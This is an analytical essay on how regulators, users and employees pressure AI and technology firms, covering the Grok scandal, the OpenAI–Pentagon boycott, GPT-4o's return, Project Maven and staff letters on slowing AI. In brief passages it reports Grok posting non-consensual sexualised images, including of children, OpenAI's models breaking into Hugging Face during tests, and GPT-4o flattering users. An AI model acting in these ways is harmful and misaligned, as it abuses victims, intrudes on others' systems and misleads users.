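Both three-day decisions temporarily stopped an activity that the government already regulated. American aviation officials could ground a plane without asking Congress, but they let the 737 MAX fly for more than four months after the first crash, in October 2018, and acted only after China, the European Union and many others had grounded it. The second crash made the first look like part of a pattern, which fits Kingdon's view that two events close together have more effect than one. Congress took until December 2020, 21 months after the second crash, to pass a law changing how the government certifies aircraft.

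The laws that passed quickly had all been started before the shock. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had hardly reached American patients, because an official at the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill in Congress, which the thalidomide story revived. The resulting law is best known for requiring companies to prove that their drugs work, although thalidomide's problem was safety. The lag again depends on the starting point, and is more than ten months if counted from November 1961, when the drug's West German maker withdrew it.

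Alastair Mactaggart, a California property developer, was already collecting signatures for a public vote on privacy when newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He offered to withdraw his proposal if legislators passed a law by June 28, 2018, the last day he could do so. They passed it that day, and its main rules took effect 18 months later, in January 2020. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, Congress could build NASA around an aviation research agency that had existed since 1915. NASA opened three days short of a year after the launch.

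The order on AI was the slowest decision in the table, even though President Biden didn't need a vote in Congress. It set new policy in many areas at once, including safety testing, immigration and government purchasing, and ChatGPT hadn't created an emergency with a fixed deadline. An executive order isn't always quick, but it is usually easier to undo than a law. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, after less than 15 months, whereas the 1962 drug law still shapes how American officials approve medicines.

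This list also includes only shocks that were followed by some response. If four of ten shocks each led to a law, after three, four, ten and eleven months, a table of those laws would show an average lag of seven months. It would leave out the six shocks that led to no law, so it would not show that the chance of a law within a year was only 40%.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) shows governments responding less well. One example is the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, which by then had led to some efforts to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous but to no significant change in policy. Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for some of this research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. The collection also includes slower successes, such as the law on medical experiments that the United States passed in 1974, two years after the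 public learned that researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Even this collection probably leaves out many warnings that had no effect, since people seldom remember them.

### Grok and the ban on "nudification"

AI has already produced one case that went all the way from public outrage to law. In the last days of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Most of the pictures showed women who hadn't consented, and some showed children. By January 2, 2026, the images were international news, and India's technology ministry had given X 72 hours to report on its response.

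Grok's developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, also owned X, so one firm controlled both the tool and the place where the images spread. On January 9, a week after the story broke, it introduced its first restriction, limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers. Ofcom, the British media regulator, had given X until that day to explain itself. The British government called the change insulting to victims because it turned an abusive feature into a paid one.

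National regulators then acted within days. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 14, twelve days after the story broke, X said it would stop all users, including paying ones, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Reporters soon found that Grok's separate app would still produce such images. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26.

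These officials were mostly using powers they already had. Ofcom could investigate under a 2023 law and the Commission under a 2022 one. In 2025, Britain's Parliament had also made it a crime to create intimate images of someone without consent, but the government hadn't yet brought the offense into force. On January 12 it promised to do so.

The new European law took much longer. The EU added a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, to its AI Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package came into force on July 27, 2026, and the ban has applied since December 2, eleven months after the story broke. That is quick for EU legislation, and it was possible because the Commission had already proposed the package in November 2025, before the scandal, so supporters of a ban could add it to an existing bill. The package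 was originally meant largely to relax the AI Act, and it also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later.

X seems to have responded more to regulators than to its users, since both of its restrictions followed official demands or threats. But public anger probably explains why so many regulators acted within the same two weeks. The harm was easy to understand, anyone could see the images, and the victims could speak for themselves. All of this was less true of the break-in at Hugging Face six months later. X could also comply by limiting a single feature. A developer ordered by its government to stop training its best model would have far more to lose, and a much stronger reason to go to court or wait for attention to fade.

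## How users put pressure on technology firms

X restricted Grok only after regulators stepped in, but other technology firms have changed course within days of complaints from their users. Users can act faster than governments because they don't need a majority, a legal power or a hearing to cancel a subscription.

### Exit and voice

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more inclined to complain first. Exit costs a firm money, but the firm learns little from it, since a customer who cancels may be protesting or just saving money. People who complain explain the problem, but a firm can ignore them more easily if they have nowhere else to go.

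On purely commercial grounds, a firm should give in when

N × m × t + R > C

- N is the number of paying users it expects to lose unless it gives in.
- m is the revenue from each of them per month.
- t is how many months they stay away.
- R is the reputational cost, such as trouble hiring people or winning new customers.
- C is the cost of the concession.

Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month, and users who leave over an unpopular contract stay away for six months, so each departure costs the firm $120. Keeping the contract unchanged would also cost $8 million in reputational damage, while rewriting it would cost $20 million. The firm should rewrite the contract if it expects to lose more than 100,000 users. Canceling it would cost $150 million, which would make sense only if the firm expected to lose almost 1.2 million users. Users are therefore much more likely to win a change in the terms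 than an end to the deal.

Users can put pressure on a firm faster when it is easy to switch to a rival. Suppose a firm would give in after losing 100,000 users if they stayed away for six months. If switching takes a few minutes and 50,000 people leave each week, losses reach that level in two weeks. If people must first move years of saved work and only 10,000 leave each week, it takes ten weeks, and by then most of the public attention will have gone. But easy switching also makes it easier for users to return. If they return after three months instead of six, the firm can hold out until it expects to lose 200,000.

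Switching between chatbots is easy for many people, though not for everyone. The historian Rutger Bregman, quoted in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, said that it takes ten seconds and costs "essentially zero". Wu (2026) argues more cautiously in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that another model is a real alternative only if people can carry over the habits and ways of working they have built up. In a small survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 20% of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would move to a competitor if the price rose by 25%, and 44% said they would keep their plan. Respondents were answering a hypothetical question about price, so the results are weak evidence of how many would leave on principle.

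### The Pentagon deal, day by day

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026 is the best-documented test of user pressure on an AI developer. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

- Friday, February 27: President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announces that his company will supply models for the Pentagon's classified network.
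- Saturday, February 28: OpenAI publishes part of the contract and says that it rules out mass domestic surveillance. Americans delete the ChatGPT app in unusual numbers, and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, becomes the top app in Apple's US App Store.
- Sunday, March 1: ChatGPT's US downloads fall for a second day. Altman spends part of the weekend defending the deal on X.
- Monday, March 2: Altman tells employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI publishes additional contract wording on surveillance.
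- Tuesday, March 3: Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the two sides have agreed on the new wording but haven't formally signed it. Activists have called a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters for the same day.

News stories widely repeated that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295%, a figure from the app-data firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, compared US uninstalls of the mobile app on February 28 with those the day before. The 295% rise means that the daily total roughly quadrupled, while the usual day-to-day change over the previous month was 9%. From February 28 to March 3, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days.

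A quadrupling of uninstalls doesn't show how many people left, because Sensor Tower didn't publish the actual number. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can keep using ChatGPT in a browser. The app's daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but Lee reports that the number of users was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Much of the drop was therefore probably the usual weekend dip.

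Claude's rise had begun before the deal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reports that Claude ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February and had stayed in the top ten since, but Sensor Tower places it more than 20 places below the top on February 22. The data firm Apptopia, in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), attributes Claude's success largely to a better product and campaigns for app installs, and little of it to the dispute. That may well explain the climb since January, but not why people deleted a rival's app the day after the deal.

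The QuitGPT boycott campaign also began before OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Activists created it after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. About 17,000 people had signed up at that stage. In the days after the deal, the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million participants, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, and then 2.5 million, according to Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

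These totals include people who signed up on the website or shared a boycott message, so they don't measure canceled subscriptions, and someone who did both might be counted twice. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports that the count had reached four million and that the campaign bases it on signatures, shares and "credible app usage data". *Raving Against the Machine* describes the four million as people who canceled, but nobody has established that.

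### What OpenAI changed

The new wording bars the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows that the original contract restricted only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". The revised version also covers personal data the government buys, such as location records from data brokers. OpenAI added that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

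OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon stood. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock called the surveillance wording a significant improvement but pointed out that it didn't address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Other lawyers doubted that anyone could enforce the wording. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's changing explanations had raised more questions about how far the company would go to please the government.

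This outcome fits the yielding condition well. Officials said they had never intended mass surveillance, so both sides gave up relatively little by putting a ban in writing, whereas OpenAI would have lost up to $200 million and perhaps the government's goodwill by giving up the contract. OpenAI acted within three days, long before it could have known how many subscribers would leave for good, so it must have been responding to the losses it feared or to the damage to its reputation.

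OpenAI also faced pressure from people other than its users. Many of its employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and lawyers and journalists were publicly criticizing the contract in detail. Because all of this happened over one weekend, nobody can say how much of the concession was due to users.

### Whether usage recovered

More Americans deleted ChatGPT after the concession than before it. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that uninstalls peaked in the week of March 9–15, at about 200% above the app's average. Either the new terms didn't satisfy people, or many heard about the deal only later. According to Futurism, uninstalls in March were 413% higher than in the same month a year earlier, and uninstalls in April were 132% higher. An app with more users will have more uninstalls anyway, but the smaller increase in April suggests that the wave of uninstalls was fading.

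ChatGPT's downloads recovered within a week. Claude had more daily US downloads than ChatGPT only from March 1 to 5, according to Huang's figures, and ChatGPT has led since then by a smaller margin than before.

ChatGPT's share of American chatbot use didn't recover in the same way, though the boycott can explain only part of that. Among seven leading apps, its share of daily US users had already fallen from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. It fell to 38.7% in March, while Claude's share rose from about 4% to 10%, according to Apptopia. Claude's share grew much more than in earlier months, so the dispute probably won it users who stayed for at least a few weeks.

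ChatGPT kept growing worldwide. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), it had about 900 million weekly users in February and 1.2 billion by early November. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, from the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports more than 50 million individual subscribers in February and more than 100 million paying users in December. The second figure may include business accounts, but even then the increase is large. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott.

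### The return of GPT-4o

Users had won a quicker and more complete victory over OpenAI the previous summer. On August 7, 2025, the company released GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT without notice, including GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warm style. Complaints filled a question-and-answer session that Altman held on Reddit the next day. He replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Willison, 2025), and promised to restore the model for subscribers. By August 12, every paying user had it back. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some users had also canceled their subscriptions.

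All the conditions favored the users. They noticed the loss of GPT-4o as soon as they opened the app, many were paying customers, and OpenAI could reverse the change by making the model available again. Users also had a strong reason to complain rather than leave, because no rival offered GPT-4o.

A firm can give in to users when protest is loudest and withdraw the concession once fewer people care. OpenAI's concession lasted six months. In January 2026 the company gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13 despite another round of protest. OpenAI said in *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The share was higher among users who could choose it, since most ChatGPT users don't pay and had no access to it. With hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand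 people. But OpenAI had less to lose by then, because most people had moved to newer models. It also had a reason to retire GPT-4o, which critics considered too eager to agree with its users.

### #DeleteFacebook

In 2018 a much larger outcry led to very few departures. On March 20, three days after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Brian Acton, who had co-founded WhatsApp and sold it to Facebook, told his Twitter followers to delete Facebook, and #DeleteFacebook spread around the world. On March 21 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to limit the data that outside apps could collect. He also told The New York Times that he hadn't seen a meaningful number of people delete their accounts.

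The company's results supported him. Facebook had 184 million daily users in the United States and Canada at the end of 2017 and 185 million in each of the next two quarters. But in a Pew survey from May and June 2018, 26% of American adults who used Facebook said they had deleted the app from their phone in the past year, and 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more. Most people evidently came back, and the scandal can't account for all of these breaks because the question covered a whole year.

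People found it hard to leave Facebook mainly because they would lose touch with friends and groups who stayed, so leaving made sense only if many others left too. A chatbot works just as well if your friends use a different one, which makes ChatGPT easier to leave than Facebook was.

Facebook kept its users, but the outcry still had an effect through California's privacy law.

### How long boycotts last

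Research on older boycotts suggests that their effects can last many months or not appear at all. In 2003 some Americans called for a boycott of French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. The economists Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated that the boycott lasted about six months and reduced sales by 26% at its peak and 13% on average. But Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues analyzed the same episode and found no effect after accounting for the season and an existing decline in French wine sales. A similar problem arises with ChatGPT, whose American share was already falling before the Pentagon deal.

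Some campaigns even increase sales. In July 2020 the head of the food company Goya praised President Trump. Trump's opponents called for a boycott, while his supporters urged people to buy more. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22%, then returned to normal within three weeks. By contrast, Bud Light's American sales fell by more than a quarter in spring 2023 after a promotion with a transgender influencer angered conservatives, and they were still well down at the end of the year. Drinkers could find a very similar beer on the same shelf, and they had little reason to switch back once they had formed a new habit.

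Boycotts may influence firms more through publicity than through lost sales. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies that drew national news coverage between 1990 and 2005, and found that about a quarter led to some concession. Firms were more likely to concede when the boycott got more coverage and when their reputation had already been declining. If that pattern holds for AI, users have the most influence in the first week or two, while the media are still interested, even if their boycott goes on for months.

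### When users can't see the problem

In all of these cases, people objected to a product, a statement or a contract that they could see or read about. They would have nothing comparable to object to if a company trained a dangerous model or used one only internally. Changes to ChatGPT can already be hard to detect. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch to a different model partway through a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked. As Wu notes, users mostly have to infer such changes from the replies they get, but the public gets no replies from a model that is still in training.

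Similarly, in the Pentagon case, users could read the new wording but couldn't check what the military then did with the models on a classified network.

Users could still respond to unseen work if an employee, a regulator or the company told them about it, but they would then need a better alternative. On September 9, 2026, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argued that the leading developers were knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without public consent. He cited an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Someone angry about the Pentagon deal could switch to Claude the same afternoon, but someone who objects to all the leading developers has to give up a tool they may use every day at work. Marcus's call had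 no obvious effect on the growth of ChatGPT, which gained about 200 million weekly users in the two months to early November.

Pausing the training of a new model would also be a far more expensive concession, because the developer could lose its lead over rivals and the revenue it expected from the model. If a pause cost the firm in the earlier example $2 billion, pausing would save it money only if it expected more than 16 million subscribers to leave for six months otherwise. A developer might still pause for other reasons, but the threat of lost subscriptions would seldom be enough by itself.

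### Business customers and investors

A business customer's decision carries more weight than an individual subscriber's. A company that pays $25 a month for each of 50,000 employees brings in $15 million a year, as much as 62,500 individual subscribers at $20 a month. It can also ask for information that the public never gets, and use its contract to require security checks or incident reports. However, it usually can't leave in a weekend, because it may have built its own software around a model or be tied to a yearly contract. It also has more reason to ask about the safety of its data than about the safety of the developer's next model.

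A large customer can push a firm in the opposite direction from the public. The Pentagon, a customer of Anthropic, threatened to leave unless the company placed fewer limits on its models. Anthropic accepted the loss, so a developer's principles can sometimes outweigh its commercial interests.

Investors can make the loss of users matter sooner, because they value a firm by its expected growth. After the Cambridge Analytica story, Facebook's share price fell by about 18% in ten days, although almost no users had left. It had recovered by mid-May. OpenAI may be more sensitive to investors' fears about growth. Futurism reports that OpenAI's finance chief warned, amid rumors of a stock market listing, that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts unless revenue grew much faster.

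That financial need gives investors a reason to want an unpopular contract fixed quickly, but also a reason to resist a pause in training, since they are counting on better models to produce the growth. They would be more likely to support a pause if they thought an accident could bring lawsuits or a government ban that cost them more than the delay.

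## How employees put pressure on technology firms

Some of the people building a dangerous model can object to it before users have heard of it. Employees have won concessions from technology firms within days, though often for reasons that had little to do with safety.

### Why staff can act sooner than the public

Employees often learn of a problem before outsiders do, without waiting for the company to disclose it. But they can't know what their employer has missed. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Large firms also limit which employees can see sensitive projects.

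Staff can organize quickly because they already share offices, mailing lists and chat channels. On October 25, 2018, The New York Times reported that Google had paid a senior executive $90 million when he left after an accusation of sexual misconduct. A week later, about 20,000 employees walked out of Google's offices worldwide. A week after that, the company stopped requiring employees to take sexual harassment claims to private arbitration. This all took 14 days, about as long as Germany's large and experienced anti-nuclear movement needed to organize its first mass marches after Fukushima.

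Some employees also have leverage because they are hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that top AI researchers are so scarce that companies competing for them have offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A researcher who leaves for a rival sets the developer back and helps the rival. In Hirschman's terms, a credible threat of exit strengthens these employees' voice. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

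### What holds staff back

An employee who quits gives up far more than a customer who cancels a subscription. AI developers pay their staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs to keep, only after they have stayed for a set time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested.

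Equity also gives employees who stay a reason to oppose a slowdown. Suppose an engineer holds shares worth $2 million and expects a six-month pause in training to reduce the company's value by 20%. If she campaigned for the pause and succeeded, she would expect to lose $400,000.

Confidentiality agreements can keep even former employees quiet. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Within about a week, OpenAI told former staff that it wouldn't enforce these promises. On June 4, current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter asking developers not to punish staff who raise concerns about risks. Axios doubted that a list of signatures would change the companies' course. Legislation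 took longer than OpenAI's change of policy, and California gave some AI whistleblowers legal protection in September 2025, more than 15 months after the letter.

Firms can also fire employees. In April 2024, Google fired 28 employees the day after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and later raised the total to about 50. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi treats the OpenAI firings as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent has limits. They may make colleagues who are thinking of speaking out more cautious, even though mishandling sensitive information isn't the same as dissent.

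### Google and Project Maven

Google's employees took about three months to get the company to agree to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to analyze drone footage. The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement on March 6, 2018. By early April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war. About 4,000 eventually signed, roughly 5% of the workforce, and about a dozen employees resigned. On June 1, 87 days after the story, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract when it ended in 2019.

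Google could give in easily. The contract was reportedly worth as little as $9 million to the company at first, though executives hoped it would eventually bring in much more, and letting it expire was simpler than breaking it. A week later, Google also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

Google's employees changed what the company did for several years, but they didn't end Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors. Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), so that concession lasted less than seven years.

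### OpenAI's five days

The fastest and largest staff revolt at an AI developer returned Sam Altman to his job as chief executive of OpenAI. The board removed him on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. On Monday, employees published a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised all of them jobs. About 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman. Late on Tuesday, four days after his removal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would be replaced.

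Almost all the pressures that usually discourage staff from protesting encouraged OpenAI's employees to do so. Microsoft offered to match their pay, so leaving would have cost them little. Staying under the old board could have cost them a lot, because Altman's removal had put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Once most colleagues had signed the letter threatening to leave, refusing may have felt riskier than joining in. Nobody knows how many would have left, because the board gave in first.

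Employees did not apply this pressure in support of a safety demand. OpenAI had given its nonprofit board the power to overrule commercial interests, and staff complained in their letter that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Two of the directors who lost their seats, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked on AI governance. The board never showed that Altman had created a specific danger, so many employees may simply have thought it had made a bad decision. But the episode suggests that staff could stop a board from slowing a company down as easily as they could push the company to slow down.

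### The February 2026 letter on military AI

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees released an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, with a demand closer to safety and far fewer signatures. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they urged both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic was refusing similar Pentagon demands at the time.

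According to Axios, more than 160 Google employees and more than 40 OpenAI employees had signed the joint letter by the evening of February 26. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gives 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI for February 28. Those signatories were about 0.3% of the staff of Google's parent company and around 1% of OpenAI's staff, compared with the roughly 90% of OpenAI's staff who signed a letter in 2023. The total number of signatures on the joint letter later approached a thousand.

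The letter was partly an attempt to solve Granovetter's threshold problem. The signers, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, wrote that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, which could work only if "none of us know where the others stand". A public list of signers lets people at one firm see how many at the other would support them.

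OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the day after Axios counted those first 200 signatures, and revised the surveillance terms three days later under pressure from users as well as employees. Google was reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon too. The letter may have helped improve OpenAI's terms, but it didn't get the two companies to hold out together. It appealed to their leaders without threatening a mass resignation, so ignoring it was less risky than ignoring the 2023 letter.

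### Pacing the Frontier

The largest joint statement by AI company staff came five months later, and many of their bosses signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28, makes a short argument:

- AI could make the future dramatically better, but this isn't guaranteed.
- The leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody knows how much this would speed up progress, but AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it.
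- Society may therefore need the option to buy time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight.
- Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools to slow the whole field deliberately don't exist yet.

The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those technical and political tools. It doesn't ask any company to pause, so someone who opposes slowing down today can still sign it. That probably helps explain its reach.

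akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy of the list saved that evening, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within about a day.

Only a small share of the labs' employees had signed the open letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, cites a rough count from LinkedIn profiles: 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. He notes that the best-known researchers signed at a much higher rate.

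The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but staff probably began work on it before the disclosure. By August 2 the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). About 86% of them were there on the first day, so organizers must have collected many in advance. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* also mentions that Bloomberg had reported the letter was circulating before its release. The break-in may have persuaded some people to sign, or just given the letter a larger audience.

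### Staff pressure or company policy

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the letter looks more like a position management shared than a demand staff forced on it. On June 4, almost eight weeks before the letter was published, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Notebookcheck names two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as the organizers. Both accounts can be true, since organizers who want a company's chief scientist to sign have good reason to show the company a draft.

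Endorsing the letter also required almost nothing of the companies, because its request was to the government. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". According to the letter, a company that stopped alone would only hand its lead to a less careful rival. This is a reasonable argument against a long pause by one company, but not against companies starting to design the tools themselves. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, wrote beside his signature that he would like them to do so before the government gets involved.

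Some critics suspected that the large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter understated the danger. The letter may have needed careful wording to get so many executives to sign, but that wording makes it weaker evidence of what staff would demand if their employer disagreed.

There are also signs of real pressure from employees. Almost a quarter of the first-day signatories, 267 people, withheld their names, which would be strange if everyone felt they were only repeating company policy, though some may have worried about online abuse or future employers instead. Meta fits the pressure explanation better than OpenAI does. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival developers for talking too much about doom. ABC7's *Employees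 at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the letter and Google didn't immediately respond.

Staff pressure can also help executives do what they already want. A chief executive who favors a pause has to explain it to investors, who understand the argument that "our best researchers will leave otherwise". The letter gave politicians a similar argument. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed the letter a week after publication and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*).

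### Safety researchers who leave

A resignation can draw attention to a danger faster than a petition, because one person can decide to resign in an evening. But most resignations get little notice. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the posts of three researchers who left over safety:

| Researcher | Left | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
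| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million, in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 100 million, within days |

Coxon had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Six weeks later, on September 8, he announced he was leaving and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Several colleagues who were staying publicly backed him. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill all humans and said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty.

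Coxon was less senior than some of the people who had given similar warnings, so rank doesn't explain why he reached so many people. Lichtenberg suggests that opposition to data centers had prepared the public to listen, but also points out that a post can spread largely because it is already spreading, whatever its merits. His comparison can't separate these explanations, and the Hugging Face break-in had also made the danger more concrete.

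The effect on the companies is harder to establish. A week after Coxon's post, Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). But Altman had talked in July about pacing AI, and OpenAI's chief scientist had warned against racing at maximum speed two days before Coxon resigned. The resignation may have sped up a decision that was already under way.

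Departures may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause some of its model work in August 2026. The heads of its safety systems and ethics work had recently left, as had two others who had led safety-related teams. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Freedman is an outsider, though, and those who left may have had other reasons.

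An employee's resignation makes news because of their influence inside the firm, but they lose that influence by leaving. Hirschman warned that the people who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave, which leaves fewer critics inside. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a common pattern in technology firms, in which a company gradually withdraws support from a safety team, some members speak out, and the company then breaks up the team and says that safety is everyone's job. OpenAI dissolved its team for controlling superintelligent AI within days of the departures of its co-leaders, Leike and Sutskever. Coxon's case went better for the critics partly because colleagues like Hubinger stayed and could keep arguing from inside.

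### When employee campaigns succeed

Research on employee activism mostly covers slower campaigns than these. In a 2004 book, the sociologist Nicole Raeburn found that most of the first large American companies to offer equal benefits to gay and lesbian employees' partners did so after organized groups of their own employees had pushed for it, often for years. Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford later found that when companies known for resisting activists adopted these benefits, others were more likely to follow. If the same is true in the AI industry, a concession by Meta might influence other companies more than one by Anthropic.

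In a 2020 paper on activism by AI researchers, Haydn Belfield attributed much of the researchers' success to their scarcity and shared professional culture. The cases above broadly support this, but they also suggest that staff, like users, win mainly when the firm has to give up little, as Google did over Maven. At OpenAI in 2023, meeting the staff's demand meant that the directors lost their seats, but it protected the company's value. No comparable campaign has yet made a leading developer give up something central to its business against its management's wishes.

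Staff may have more success in changing a company's politics. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. But OpenAI attributes its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology, and its executives were also facing a public backlash. These changes took months, but they could speed up the response to a later incident if the new laws give officials powers they can use the same day.

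### When AI does the staff's work

Employees' influence depends on the company needing them, and AI is taking over some of their work. Willison reports that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own tool, Claude Code. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern.

When people do all the work at an AI developer, losing half the researchers to a walkout cuts output by half. If AI does 80% of the work without help, the same walkout cuts output by only 10%. But if people still have to choose the AI's tasks and check its results, output could fall by nearly half even though AI does most of the work. Developers today are probably closer to this last case, because an AI that writes most of the code doesn't necessarily decide what to build. The remaining staff may even be harder to replace for a while, since each of them directs more work.

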